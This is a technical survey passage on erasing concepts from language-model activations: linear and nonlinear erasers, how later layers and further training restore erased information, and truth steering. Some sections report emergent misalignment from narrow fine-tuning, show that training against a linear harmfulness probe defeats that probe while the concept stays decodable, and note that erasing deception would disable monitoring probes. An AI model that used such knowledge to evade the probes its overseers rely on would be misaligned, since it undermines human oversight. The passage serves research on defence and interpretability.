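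How much linear erasure leaves behind also depends on the concept. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tested three concepts in the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. After LEACE, a new multilayer probe beat the majority baseline by an average of 18.6 points. Deleting the two directions in which the class covariances differed most reduced the margin to 8.9 points, so differences in spread accounted for roughly half the leak.

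The results varied widely between concepts. For sycophancy, the probe's accuracy after both steps was 56.3%, against a baseline of 56.0%. Accuracy was still 14.8 points above the baseline for gender and 11.5 points above it for whether a response was safe. Some of the remaining signal could still come from differences in spread, since two directions can't account for every difference between two large covariance matrices. The probe was also small, with 128 hidden units and at most 200 training steps, so these figures are best read as lower bounds.

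### Linear classifiers that leak together

A concept can leak even to probes that aren't usually called nonlinear. A *log-linear* classifier computes one linear score per answer and turns the scores into probabilities, as logistic regression does for two answers. *Log-linear guardedness* means that such a classifier, trained to predict the concept, gains almost nothing from the activations. Even then, a second classifier can recover the concept from a many-way classifier's answers, as the example of the four clusters showed.

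Two linear classifiers in sequence are enough to extract information about the concept from the coordinate with standard deviations 1 and 2. The first chooses among three answers with scores x, 1.36 and −x, so it picks the middle answer exactly when x lies between −1.36 and 1.36. The second receives only that choice and guesses "no concept" for the middle answer and "concept" for the other two. It is right 66% of the time, as often as the best quadratic predictor. With fifty such coordinates and a three-way classifier for each, counting the middle answers identifies the class more than 99% of the time.

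If the edited activations will feed a classifier with many classes, such as professions or topics, the test should also check whether the concept can be predicted from that classifier's output.

### Erasing in a kernel's feature space

A *kernel* measures the similarity of two activations, x and y. Each kernel corresponds to a list of features Φ, and the similarity is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(y). For a quadratic kernel, the features include squares and products of coordinates. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ|x − y|²), has infinitely many features.

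In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) do linear erasure on the features, using R-LACE's game. Computing the game directly takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so they approximate the features with a much shorter list. Erasure gives them an edited list of features, but a language model needs an activation, so they train a network to turn each original activation into one whose features match the edited list.

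After linear erasure, a kernel classifier still recovered gender from GloVe and BERT vectors with over 99% accuracy. Kernel erasure protected against a classifier using the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover gender.

This is expected for a quadratic kernel, which can match means and covariances but leave differences in shape. The Gaussian kernel's failure is more surprising, because two distributions with the same average Gaussian features must be identical. Erasure would be complete if the network could find an activation that exactly matched each edited feature list. But every activation has a Gaussian feature list of length 1, because its similarity to itself is 1, and projecting out a direction shortens the list unless it was already perpendicular to that direction. No activation exactly matches a shortened list, so the network can only find an approximate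 match.

Someone could also provide the edited features themselves. Their class means are equal, so they are linearly guarded, but a nonlinear predictor may still recover the concept from them, as it may from ordinary activations after mean projection. Akbari and colleagues make this criticism of kernel erasers in general.

### Deleting directions until the distributions match

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* uses a kernel only to measure nonlinear leakage. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the length of the mean difference computed on kernel features instead of activations. After removing the linear signal, the method uses gradient descent to search for an orthogonal projection that makes this discrepancy small. The user chooses how many directions to keep.

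The results on biographies show how the damage builds up. Both columns give the accuracy of multilayer probes in percent. Chance accuracy for gender is 53.5%.

| Directions kept, out of 768 | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no edit) | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| 767 (LEACE) | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| 600 | 86.3 | 76.7 |
| 350 | 67.4 | 72.7 |
| 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

Gender is spread across many directions, so a slightly larger projection wouldn't remove it. Deleting 168 directions still leaves 86% accuracy in predicting gender, and getting within 3 percentage points of chance requires deleting more than 600. A projection can't change the shape of a class, so where the classes differ in shape, it can only delete the directions in which they differ.

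### Rewriting the activations with a network

Most recent erasers therefore use nonlinear maps. Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, trains an encoder to reduce the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). On n examples it equals

trace(KHLH) / n²,

where K holds the kernel similarities of the edited activations, L those of their concept labels, and H subtracts the averages. For a two-valued concept this is the squared maximum mean discrepancy times a constant. With a Gaussian kernel its true value is zero only if the activations are independent of the concept.

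Minimising HSIC alone could collapse all activations to a point, so the training objective also rewards the encoder for keeping its output dependent on the original activations and, if available, on task labels. A second step re-expresses the output in features that are uncorrelated with the concept and strongly related to what should be kept, and then the two steps repeat.

The last few percentage points of accuracy take the longest to remove. On BERT representations of biographies, without task labels, lowering gender-prediction accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, while lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds. Avitan and colleagues also point out that the output may have a different number of entries from the original activation, in which case it can't be put back into the model unchanged.

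MANCE, their own method, keeps the format. It assumes that natural activations lie near a curved surface of fewer dimensions, and that edits do less damage if they stay close to it. Each round works on one activation at a time:

1. A multilayer probe gives the direction in which its prediction of the concept changes fastest.
2. The method finds the activation's nearest neighbours among the unedited activations and computes the main directions in which they vary.
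3. It keeps only the part of the probe's direction that lies along these, giving more weight to those with more variation.
4. It reduces the activation's component along the result, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

The method runs for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight rounds. The best version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and deletes two covariance directions. When Avitan and colleagues allowed a loss of up to 3 points on a related task, MANCE++ stayed within the limit in 37 of 39 settings and left an average leakage of 0.0 points in those settings, compared with 4.0 for Obliviator.

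There are two reasons to doubt the report of zero leakage. First, for each iterative method, Avitan and colleagues chose the round with the least leakage using the same test data on which they reported the result. The language experiments had 2,400 test examples, so chance variation alone could make one of 60 rounds appear to have no leakage. Second, the method trains against a multilayer network and is tested with a smaller one, without the kernel probe that exposed the hidden leak in Akbari and colleagues' experiment. Avitan and colleagues describe their figures as measurements under a fixed probe, with no guarantee.

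The evidence also doesn't isolate the effect of the surface assumption. A version without the assumption left 6 to 10 points of leakage, but it also replaced the individual step sizes with a single global one, so either change could be responsible. MANCE took about eight minutes on a fast GPU for one model and concept, compared with four seconds for LEACE.

### Predicting the label and restoring the rest

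MUtE, Saillenfest's eraser, sends each activation through a map chosen by its predicted class. After erasure, multilayer probes fell to the majority baseline on all the real datasets he tested. The correlation between GloVe word similarities and human judgements was 0.70 before erasure and 0.71 after. But the arrangement of the words changed a lot, with only 19% of each word's closest neighbours staying the same.

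When MUtE edits activations based on wrong class predictions, the class can remain partly predictable. Suppose an activation has a single coordinate, normally distributed with variance 1 around +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The best classifier uses the sign and is right 84% of the time. One round of MUtE then subtracts 1 from positive values and adds 1 to negative ones. An activation of the first class at −0.5 is misclassified, so it moves to 0.5 instead of −1.5. After this round, the sign of the edited value still gives the class 64% of the time. Mean projection would erase this concept completely, though with only one coordinate it would also erase everything else. Later rounds of MUtE can correct some of these errors, and gender in BERT's biographies is so easy to predict that few texts get the wrong edit.

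*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) trains an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder turns the activation X into an edited vector R, and the decoder estimates X from R and the true concept label Z. The loss is the squared error of this estimate plus a multiple of the HSIC between R and Z.

If the decoder restores X perfectly, then R and Z together contain all the information in X. If R is also independent of Z, it contains no information about the concept. No other vector computed from X and independent of Z can hold more information about X. Once the label is known, the uncertainty in such a vector is at most the uncertainty in X, written H(X | Z), and R reaches that limit.

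The proof assumes that the concept and an independent hidden factor together produce the activation, and that no two combinations of them produce the same activation. The independence assumption fails for biographies, where profession and gender are related. In a simulation in the paper, small violations caused only small losses. The theorem's guarantee also covers only a perfectly trained network, so an actual network still needs probing.

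### What erasure costs in task accuracy

The biographies are the closest thing to a common benchmark. The table shows probe accuracy in percent on BERT vectors. On unedited vectors, probes reach about 99% for gender and 80% for profession.

| Eraser | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| Density matching, 150 directions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | About 56 | About 56 |
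| Obliviator, with profession labels | About 56 | About 61 |
| MUtE | Near chance | 70.2 |
| Encoder and decoder (October 2026) | About 56 | About 74 |

The first three rows come from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, the MUtE row from Saillenfest, and the other three from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. Each study trained its own probes, so small differences between studies mean little. But the loss has shrunk from 20–30 points with the older networks to about 6 with the newest, which suggests that much of the earlier damage came from the methods. Probes still predict gender 2 or 3 points above chance with the newest network.

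The loss in task accuracy also depends on the model. With vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, the October method left profession accuracy at 76% and gender accuracy at 57%. On tweets, even the older networks FaRM and KRaM lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.8% to 73.9%, while MUtE lowered it to 71.0%.

### Limits on complete erasure

Some of the loss in task accuracy is unavoidable when the task and the concept are related. Suppose that 80% of tweets in one dialect are happy and 20% in the other, with the dialects equally common. If the edited activations contain no information about dialect, any classifier that uses them must label the same share of tweets, q, as happy in both dialects. Its error rate in each dialect is at least the gap between q and the true share. The two gaps average at least 0.3, so its accuracy can't exceed 70%. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* credits Zhao and Gordon (2022)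 with demonstrating the general trade-off.

Akbari and colleagues varied this relation in DeepMoji vectors of tweets and erased dialect until probes could recover it with only 55% accuracy. The table compares their results, in percent, with the limit for complete erasure when the tweets to be classified are skewed in the same way.

| Share of happy tweets in one dialect | Limit | Sentiment accuracy before | After |
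|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 75.4 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 90 | 75.6 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 80 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 70 | 72.4 | 57.8 |

All four results are well below the limit, so the limit alone doesn't explain the losses. Akbari and colleagues blame the skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of how the activations depend on dialect.

Complete erasure can remove much more information than the concept accounts for, even when no task is involved. The earlier example activation is 1 in 60% of inputs with the concept, 1 in 40% of the others, and 0 otherwise. It carries one bit of information, of which only 0.03 bits concern the concept. If a deterministic edit maps 0 and 1 to different values, the concept is still readable, so erasing it requires mapping both to the same value, which loses the whole bit. A random edit doesn't avoid this loss. If it outputs 1 with probability a for an original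 1 and with probability b for an original 0, the two classes match only when 0.6a + 0.4b = 0.4a + 0.6b. That means a = b, so the output no longer depends on the activation.

Saillenfest's ideal eraser builds on a construction by Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) that requires the two classes to have no activations in common. The theorem behind the October method requires this too. Real classes overlap at least a little, so an eraser applied to them must either leave a trace of the concept or remove something else.

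A nonlinear leak can be hard to find. Suppose the label is the product of ten ±1 coordinates hidden among 768 independent ones. Any nine of the ten are independent of the label, so the means, covariances and average products of up to nine coordinates are the same in both classes. Deleting one of the ten would erase the concept and leave the other 767 coordinates intact, but there are about 2 × 10²² possible sets of ten. Linear algebra can find the right set if the labels are error-free, but if some are wrong, the task becomes an example of *learning parity with noise*, and cryptographers have designed schemes on the assumption that this is hard. Ordinary probes would very probably score at chance.

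This makes it plausible, though unproven, that no practical method can erase every concept from every distribution and leave the rest intact, since such a method would in effect have to solve problems like this one. Ravfogel and colleagues called exhaustive nonlinear erasure an open problem in 2022, as did Saillenfest in 2026. There is no reason to think that language models encode gender or toxicity in products of ten coordinates, and the probes that detected these concepts were small. But when a probe performs at chance, a different probe, or the same one trained on more data, might still detect the concept.

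## Keeping the concept out through later layers and further training

A model's later layers compute nonlinear functions of the edited activations, so they can pick up traces of the concept that linear probes miss and make it linearly detectable again. If the model is trained further with the eraser in place, the layers before the eraser can also learn to encode the concept along a direction that the eraser doesn't delete.

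### How later layers rebuild a concept

The earlier coordinate, x, has equal class means but standard deviations of 1 and 2. Suppose the next layer has two ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. If one unit receives x and the other receives −x, their outputs add up to |x|. The average of |x| is 0.80 without the concept and 1.60 with it, so the class means differ again. A linear probe on this sum can be as accurate as the best nonlinear predictor was before the layer.

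Attention can also bring the concept back. It adds to each token's activation a weighted average of the other tokens' activations, multiplied by a matrix V. Suppose someone edits only the last token, the class means differ by δ at every other token, and those tokens always receive 70% of the attention weight. Attention then adds a difference of 0.7Vδ between the class means at the last token, and the concept is linearly readable there one layer later. Editing every token prevents this, but the attention weights depend on products of activations, so the result is still a nonlinear function of the edited activations. An eraser fitted on all tokens pooled together equalises the class means only over the pool. The means can still differ at the first token, for example, and an attention head that concentrates on that token would pass the difference on.

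Most transformers also normalise each activation, scaling it to a standard length before a layer uses it. This can separate class means that were equal. Suppose each activation has two entries, and the second is always 1. The first is always 1 in class B, but in class A it is 0 for 90% of activations and 10 for the rest. Both class means are (1, 1). After scaling every activation to length 1, the first entry averages 0.10 in class A and 0.71 in class B.

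*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports that a quantity erased from the output of the model's first block was almost fully recoverable in the second. The study used LEACE to erase a continuous measure of an object's spatial extent. A new linear probe on the edited output explained none of the measure's variance, compared with 90% before the edit. After the second block's attention step, a new probe explained 90.9%, compared with 91.2% in the unedited model. The model may have recomputed the old representation or formed a different one. Redshift, which the edit was supposed to leave alone, recovered less fully. It became harder to predict after the edit, and about half of that damage remained at the end of the encoder.

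Later layers can also hide the effect of an edit on the model's output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another compensated. Part of this "self-repair" comes from normalisation. Removing a component usually makes the activation shorter, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed perhaps 30% of the repair of an attention head's direct effect to this. In a true-or-false task on four models, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put normalisation's share at no more than 4.5%. They traced most of the compensation to directions that already opposed the removed signal in the unedited model. Of the 81 directions they tested, 68 responded roughly linearly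 to the amount of signal removed, and 52 of those were opposing directions. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, so the output changes less than it otherwise would. A small drop in performance after erasure is therefore weak evidence that a model made little use of the concept.

Frozen layers can't create information about their input, so later layers can't recover the concept if the edited activations of all the tokens together contain no information about it and no connection bypasses the edit. Mean projection removes all of this information when whole sequences of activations are shifted copies of each other and the projection deletes the shift at every token. In other cases, keeping the concept linearly unreadable requires erasing it at more than one layer.

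### Concept scrubbing

Belrose and colleagues designed *concept scrubbing* for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. Compute the first layer's activations and fit an eraser to them.
2. Apply the eraser.
3. Feed the edited activations through the next layer and fit a new eraser to the result.
4. Repeat up to the last layer.

An edit at one layer changes the activations at every later layer. If all the erasers are fitted on the clean model and then switched on together, the later ones may delete the wrong direction.

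For example, suppose the first layer's activation has two entries. The first is 1 with the concept and −1 without it. The second, s, is the coordinate whose standard deviation is 2 with the concept and 1 without it. The next layer copies the first entry and replaces s with |s|, so in the clean model the second layer's class means differ by (2, 0.8). If an eraser removes the first entry at layer one, they differ by (0, 0.8). Mean projection along the clean difference would then leave a gap of 0.74, or 93% of the 0.8. An eraser fitted on the second layer's activations after the first erasure removes the whole gap.

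Scrubbing layers in order takes a lot of storage or computation. Belrose and colleagues saved the activations of every text at the current layer, which took up to 500 GB. Recomputing them saves the space, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers. LEACE itself needs only means and covariances, which can be accumulated batch by batch. Belrose and colleagues placed each eraser directly after a normalisation step, so no rescaling could separate the class means again before the next block used the activations.

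Even a scrubbed model can use the concept nonlinearly, because a block between two erasers can still compute |s| and let it affect the prediction. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which scrubbed syntax from translation and parsing models, concludes that nonlinear encodings should be negligible, partly because linear probes failed on the encoder's last layer. Linear probes can't detect a nonlinear encoding, so this check doesn't support the conclusion. The study has better evidence that scrubbing was selective, since the edited activations were only slightly worse for translating single words, a task that needs no syntax. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) also used scrubbing, to remove the speaker's gender from speech recognition models.

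### Part of speech in LLaMA and Pythia

In the original 2023 experiment, Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven language models. They fitted the erasers on about 4 million automatically tagged tokens and tested on another 4 million. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. Spectral removal is the counterpart of mean projection for concepts with many values. The random edit deletes the same number of dimensions, chosen afresh for each batch.

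| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | Spectral removal | Token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
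| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing part of speech from LLaMA 7B raised the loss by 1.04 bits with LEACE and by 2.55 bits with spectral removal. Using only spectral removal would therefore have led to an estimate of the model's reliance on part of speech about two and a half times as high as with LEACE. In the other models, the increase was 1.2 to 2.2 times as large with spectral removal as with LEACE.

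The models were frozen and could not adjust to the edits, so the size of each edit matters even where the two methods leave the same information in place. The method that ignores the covariance makes each edit larger than necessary, by the ratio derived earlier, and each layer passes its distorted output to the next.

Some of the difference may instead arise because spectral removal, as tested here, has no constant term and so also moves the overall mean of the activations. Testing a version that keeps the mean in place would show how much of the extra loss comes from ignoring the covariance.

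The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is. All seven models did worse than this predictor after spectral removal, as did three of the Pythia models after LEACE. A model that does this badly is missing much more than part-of-speech information, so its loss isn't a sensible measure of how much it relied on that information.

The LEACE figures for LLaMA are more informative, but they could still overstate or understate how much the models rely on part of speech. The random edit deletes the same number of dimensions as LEACE, but not necessarily the same amount of variance. If part of speech occupies high-variance directions, deleting them would do more general damage than the random edit suggests. Nonlinear information about part of speech also remained, and if the models used it, the experiment underestimates their reliance.

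### One layer at a time in BERT

Belrose and colleagues' BERT experiment edited one layer at a time and let the rest of the model run as usual. LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11 and INLP at layer 6. Up to layer 8, LEACE had only a mild effect on word prediction. INLP deleted far more dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech better than the majority guess, so INLP did more damage than LEACE and erased less. This damage also makes INLP unsuitable for scrubbing, because applying it at many layers reduces a model's output to gibberish, according to Belrose and colleagues.

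They conclude from the LEACE results that BERT uses part of speech mainly in layer 11, although linear probes read it best in earlier layers. The pattern could also arise because later layers rebuild the information after an edit. BERT has 12 layers, so an edit at layer 3 leaves nine that could make the information linearly readable again, while an edit at layer 11 leaves one. Scrubbing every layer from the edited one onwards would help separate the two explanations.

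### When the layers before the eraser can change

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues suggested applying concept scrubbing during training, so that a network would never have linear access to the concept. They left open whether gradient-based optimisers would get around this by encoding the concept in completely nonlinear ways.

If the eraser stays fixed, the optimiser doesn't need a nonlinear encoding. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, prove this for a small linear network. An encoder turns the input into an activation, a fixed projection P deletes the directions that carried an unwanted feature u when P was fitted, and an output layer with weights w makes the prediction. Let e be the prediction error. Gradient descent changes the encoder's weights for u in proportion to

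−(Pw) E[e·u].

Nothing changes along the deleted directions, because P maps them to zero. But the output layer receives the permitted features along Pw, and E[e·u] is nonzero as long as u would improve the prediction. The encoder therefore starts to write u along Pw at the first step.

Suppose the activation is (c, u), where c and u are independent with variance 1. The projection deletes the second entry, the model predicts with the first, and the target is c + 0.5u, so the error is −0.5u. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a fixed output layer, one step of training changes the first entry to c + 0.05u, and 20 steps change it to c + 0.44u. The projection still deletes the second entry, but the first now contains 0.44u of the 0.5u in the target.

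Refitting the eraser during training addresses this. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) trains a network to transmit data without revealing a private attribute, and refits LEACE every five epochs. It uses a separate eraser for each value of the task label, so the guarantee holds within each label group.

A regularly refitted eraser blocks the linear routes at its own layer, but nonlinear ones may remain. Fel and colleagues tested this with bird photographs. In the training images, water birds always had a water background and land birds a land background, so training encouraged the model to use the background to predict the label. They applied LEACE at layer 9 of DINOv2, a vision model, and left all its weights trainable. At that layer, the original linear probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe 0.59, but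 a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. The class means were equal at layer 9, but the class covariances had different orientations, and the next layers turned that difference into a difference in means.

Linear erasure during training can leave a concept fully available in nonlinear form. It is less certain how much of this is due to training, because LEACE also leaves strong nonlinear traces in frozen models, as with gender in BERT's representations of biographies. Fel and colleagues do argue on theoretical grounds that training strengthens the nonlinear code when the eraser is refitted. The result also depends on the layer, since the nonlinear probe failed too when they erased the background at the last layer instead.

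When language models were trained against a probe, a weaker constraint than deletion, the concept instead remained linearly decodable. Fel and colleagues penalised harmful answers through a linear probe on the model's activations. Within 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, but a new linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. In a longer run, a nonlinear probe added at most 0.04. The penalty left other linear directions available, so the model did not have to encode the concept nonlinearly.

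Erasing a concept from fixed inputs, before any trainable layer, avoids re-encoding because training can't change the eraser's input. Quirke and Belrose consider LEACE reliable for making features harder to learn in this setting, though it hardly slowed learning in ConvNeXt V2. EleutherAI advises against using Oracle LEACE in this setting.

### Erasing during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, and it has become the main test for erasure during training. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which deletes unwanted directions throughout fine-tuning.

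Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the same kind of operation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the model process identical responses after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. He averaged the difference in activations over each response, then took the four main directions of these differences, so the method is a close relative of the mean difference. Projecting out the subspace throughout fine-tuning had a much larger effect than the alternatives:

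| Edit | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| Subspace deleted from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace deleted from activations during fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Subspace deleted from weight gradients (26.7% without this edit) | 26.6% |

Deleting the subspace only after fine-tuning removed 36% of the misalignment. The timing matters, presumably because the behaviour can spread to other directions during training.

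The projection also reduced the model's score on the narrow behaviour it was being trained for from 0.902 to zero. That behaviour was giving bad advice, scored on the same scale as misalignment, so the experiment can't show whether the projection would preserve a useful skill. The random subspace matched the deleted one in size but not in how much the model used it. All the results come from one model.

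How the direction is removed also matters. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which subtracting a persona direction during fine-tuning, instead of projecting it out, raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to the optimiser compensating when subtraction pushes the component below zero. Projection holds the component constant, so the optimiser can't compensate by pushing harder along the same direction. The experiment used only one run per condition.

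Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty instead of a projection. They decomposed the activations at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into features and found 20 that could both cause and reverse the misalignment. During fine-tuning, they penalised any strengthening of these features in the harmful direction. Averaged over six kinds of bad advice and bad code, this reduced misalignment by 93%. The trained behaviour weakened by about 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.

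The misalignment gradually returned with more epochs of training, even under strong penalties. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after the penalised one, so its return didn't require changes to later layers. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with the original model's during text generation eliminated the misalignment. A new search at that layer found more features that could steer the behaviour, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower. This fits the linear model of Fel and colleagues, in which training changes the layers before a fixed constraint so that they write the same information along directions the constraint doesn't cover.

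Mixing selected ordinary examples into the training data may be a better defence than editing activations. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared five methods in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, including steering with an "evil" persona vector during training, and found that mixing in examples worked best overall. They chose the examples by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them.

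### Whether erased information returns

Some erasers run as a separate operation each time the model processes text, while others change the weights themselves, which later training can undo directly. Nadaf found that a weight edit could fail even without further training. He projected the persona subspace out of the weights that write to the activations, then measured how strongly he had to inject it to bring the misalignment back. The edited model needed no stronger an injection than the unedited one. When he extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace he had projected out.

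Most studies of recovery concern unlearning, which changes a model's weights so that it no longer shows particular knowledge. Hiding a label in activations is a different aim, but testing for recovery is useful for both. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) applied two unlearning methods, RMU and CRISP, to 18 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-it, then fine-tuned the model on paragraphs about each concept. The paragraphs left out the answers to the test questions, so any answers that came back must have survived the unlearning. Accuracy recovered fully within two epochs. A training method meant to make unlearning more durable changed the result by only about one point.

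Fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept even when the data are unrelated to it. In networks trained on logical formulas, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that an erased clause could return after training on unrelated clauses. In image generators, *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) found that some attention heads change much less than others during fine-tuning. It proposes an erasure method that preserves the structure of these stable heads so that the concept is less likely to return.

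Fine-tuning doesn't alter an eraser that runs as a separate operation, but it can change the mean difference the eraser was fitted to. If the new mean difference is at an angle θ to the old one, projecting out the old direction leaves a fraction sin θ of the new gap between the class means. In Fel and colleagues' experiments on harmfulness, training rotated the mean difference by up to 62 degrees, at which the old projection would leave 88% of the gap. In one run, the direction turned by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. The old projection would have left 77% of the gap in that run, so a probe that still works after fine-tuning doesn't show that the old eraser does. One has to recompute the class means on the fine-tuned model with the old eraser applied, and refit the eraser if the means still differ.

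## Judging the guarantee for safety-relevant concepts

Safety research uses the mean difference for three aims: hiding information from a linear classifier, changing what a frozen model does, and making a capability unrecoverable. Making the class means equal guarantees only the first. If the concept returns after fine-tuning, that is a serious problem for a developer who publishes a model's weights, but not for someone who only wants a linear screening tool to ignore gender.

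### Three aims

| Aim | Equal class means are | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a label from a linear reader | Necessary and sufficient, under convex losses | Class means, or a new logistic regression, on held-out activations |
| Change what a frozen model does | Neither | The model's outputs, compared with control edits of the same size |
| Make a capability unrecoverable | Neither | Serious attempts to recover it, including further training |

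The linear guardedness theorem guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the erased concept from the activations. For safety concepts, though, the linear classifier is often a probe that the developer uses to monitor the model. Erasing deception from the activations would disable that probe, so erasure makes more sense for private attributes such as gender than for dangerous behaviour.

A frozen model's behaviour can change even when the class means remain different. For example, shifting all of GPT-2's states by the same vector made its text less toxic. Making the means equal also doesn't guarantee a change, because later layers can still use a difference in spread between the classes, and a model that never used the concept will behave as before.

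Behaviour also depends on the constant value at which the edit holds the component along δ. This choice doesn't affect linear guardedness, because the class means are equal after the edit whichever value is used. Centred mean projection uses the overall mean. If 90% of the fitting examples have the concept, the edit sets every activation's component along δ 90% of the way from the mean without the concept to the mean with it, and a later layer that uses this component will respond as though the concept were mostly present. If the goal is for the model to act as though the concept were absent, the edit should use the mean of the examples without it.

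Whether removing a capability requires equal means depends on the label. A model that knows no chemistry may still separate chemistry questions from cooking questions by their words alone, so equal means aren't necessary for the topic label. They are necessary for the label "this answer is correct", because any gap between the means lets a linear classifier recover part of the knowledge. Equal means aren't sufficient for either label. The knowledge may survive in nonlinear form or in the weights, and further training can bring it back from the weights. If the eraser runs as a separate operation, anyone who holds the weights can also leave it out.

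### Why the mean difference steers truth better than a classifier

The best-known causal result for a mean difference comes from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They compared directions by how well they could change whether a Llama 2 model labeled a statement true or false. They first swapped activations between true and false versions of a statement and found that the activations over its last word and final punctuation affected the label. They then fitted directions to these activations on one topic, such as which country a city is in, and tested them on another, the English meanings of Spanish words.

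To make the model treat false statements as true, they added the direction and measured

effect = (D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false),

where D is the average probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". An effect of 0 means that the edit did nothing. An effect of 1 means that the model accepted false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones. They also ran the reverse experiment, subtracting the direction from true statements. The table gives the average of the two effects.

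| Direction fitted on | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

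With the four truth datasets, the mean difference had the larger effect in seven of eight comparisons. The advantage was large in the 13B model (0.72 against 0.24 on average) and small in the 70B model (0.83 against 0.79). But the two kinds of probe classified the translation statements about equally well.

Marks and Tegmark explain this with an example in which a model stores truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that isn't at right angles to it. The unrelated feature adds noise to any reading taken along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the noise, which improves classification but turns the weights away from truth. The unrelated feature averages out in the class means, so δ still points along the truth direction. This is the difference between δ and the discriminant direction. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression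 finds exactly the discriminant direction when the classes are normally distributed and have the same covariance.

In the four-point example, let Z = +1 stand for true, so δ = (0, 2), while the logistic regression weights point along (−1, 1). Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement gives the same output from that direction's probe as the average true statement. Adding δ moves the false point (1, 0) to the true point (1, 2). Adding the logistic regression direction, (−1, 1), moves it to (0, 1), where no activation falls. If a later layer reads X₂, the first edit changes its input by 2 and the second by only 1. EleutherAI's worst-case theorem also supports using δ, because it is the only direction that never moves a useful linear readout of the labelled concept in the wrong direction.

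The scaling accounts for part of the advantage. If θ is the angle between δ and the classifier's weights, the logistic-regression edit is cos θ times as long as δ. If the model's judgment of truth depends on the component along δ, the difference in direction reduces the effect by another factor of cos θ, leaving cos²θ of it. An angle of 55 degrees would reduce the effect to a third, which is about the ratio in the 13B model. Comparing edits of equal length would show how much of the advantage comes from direction alone.

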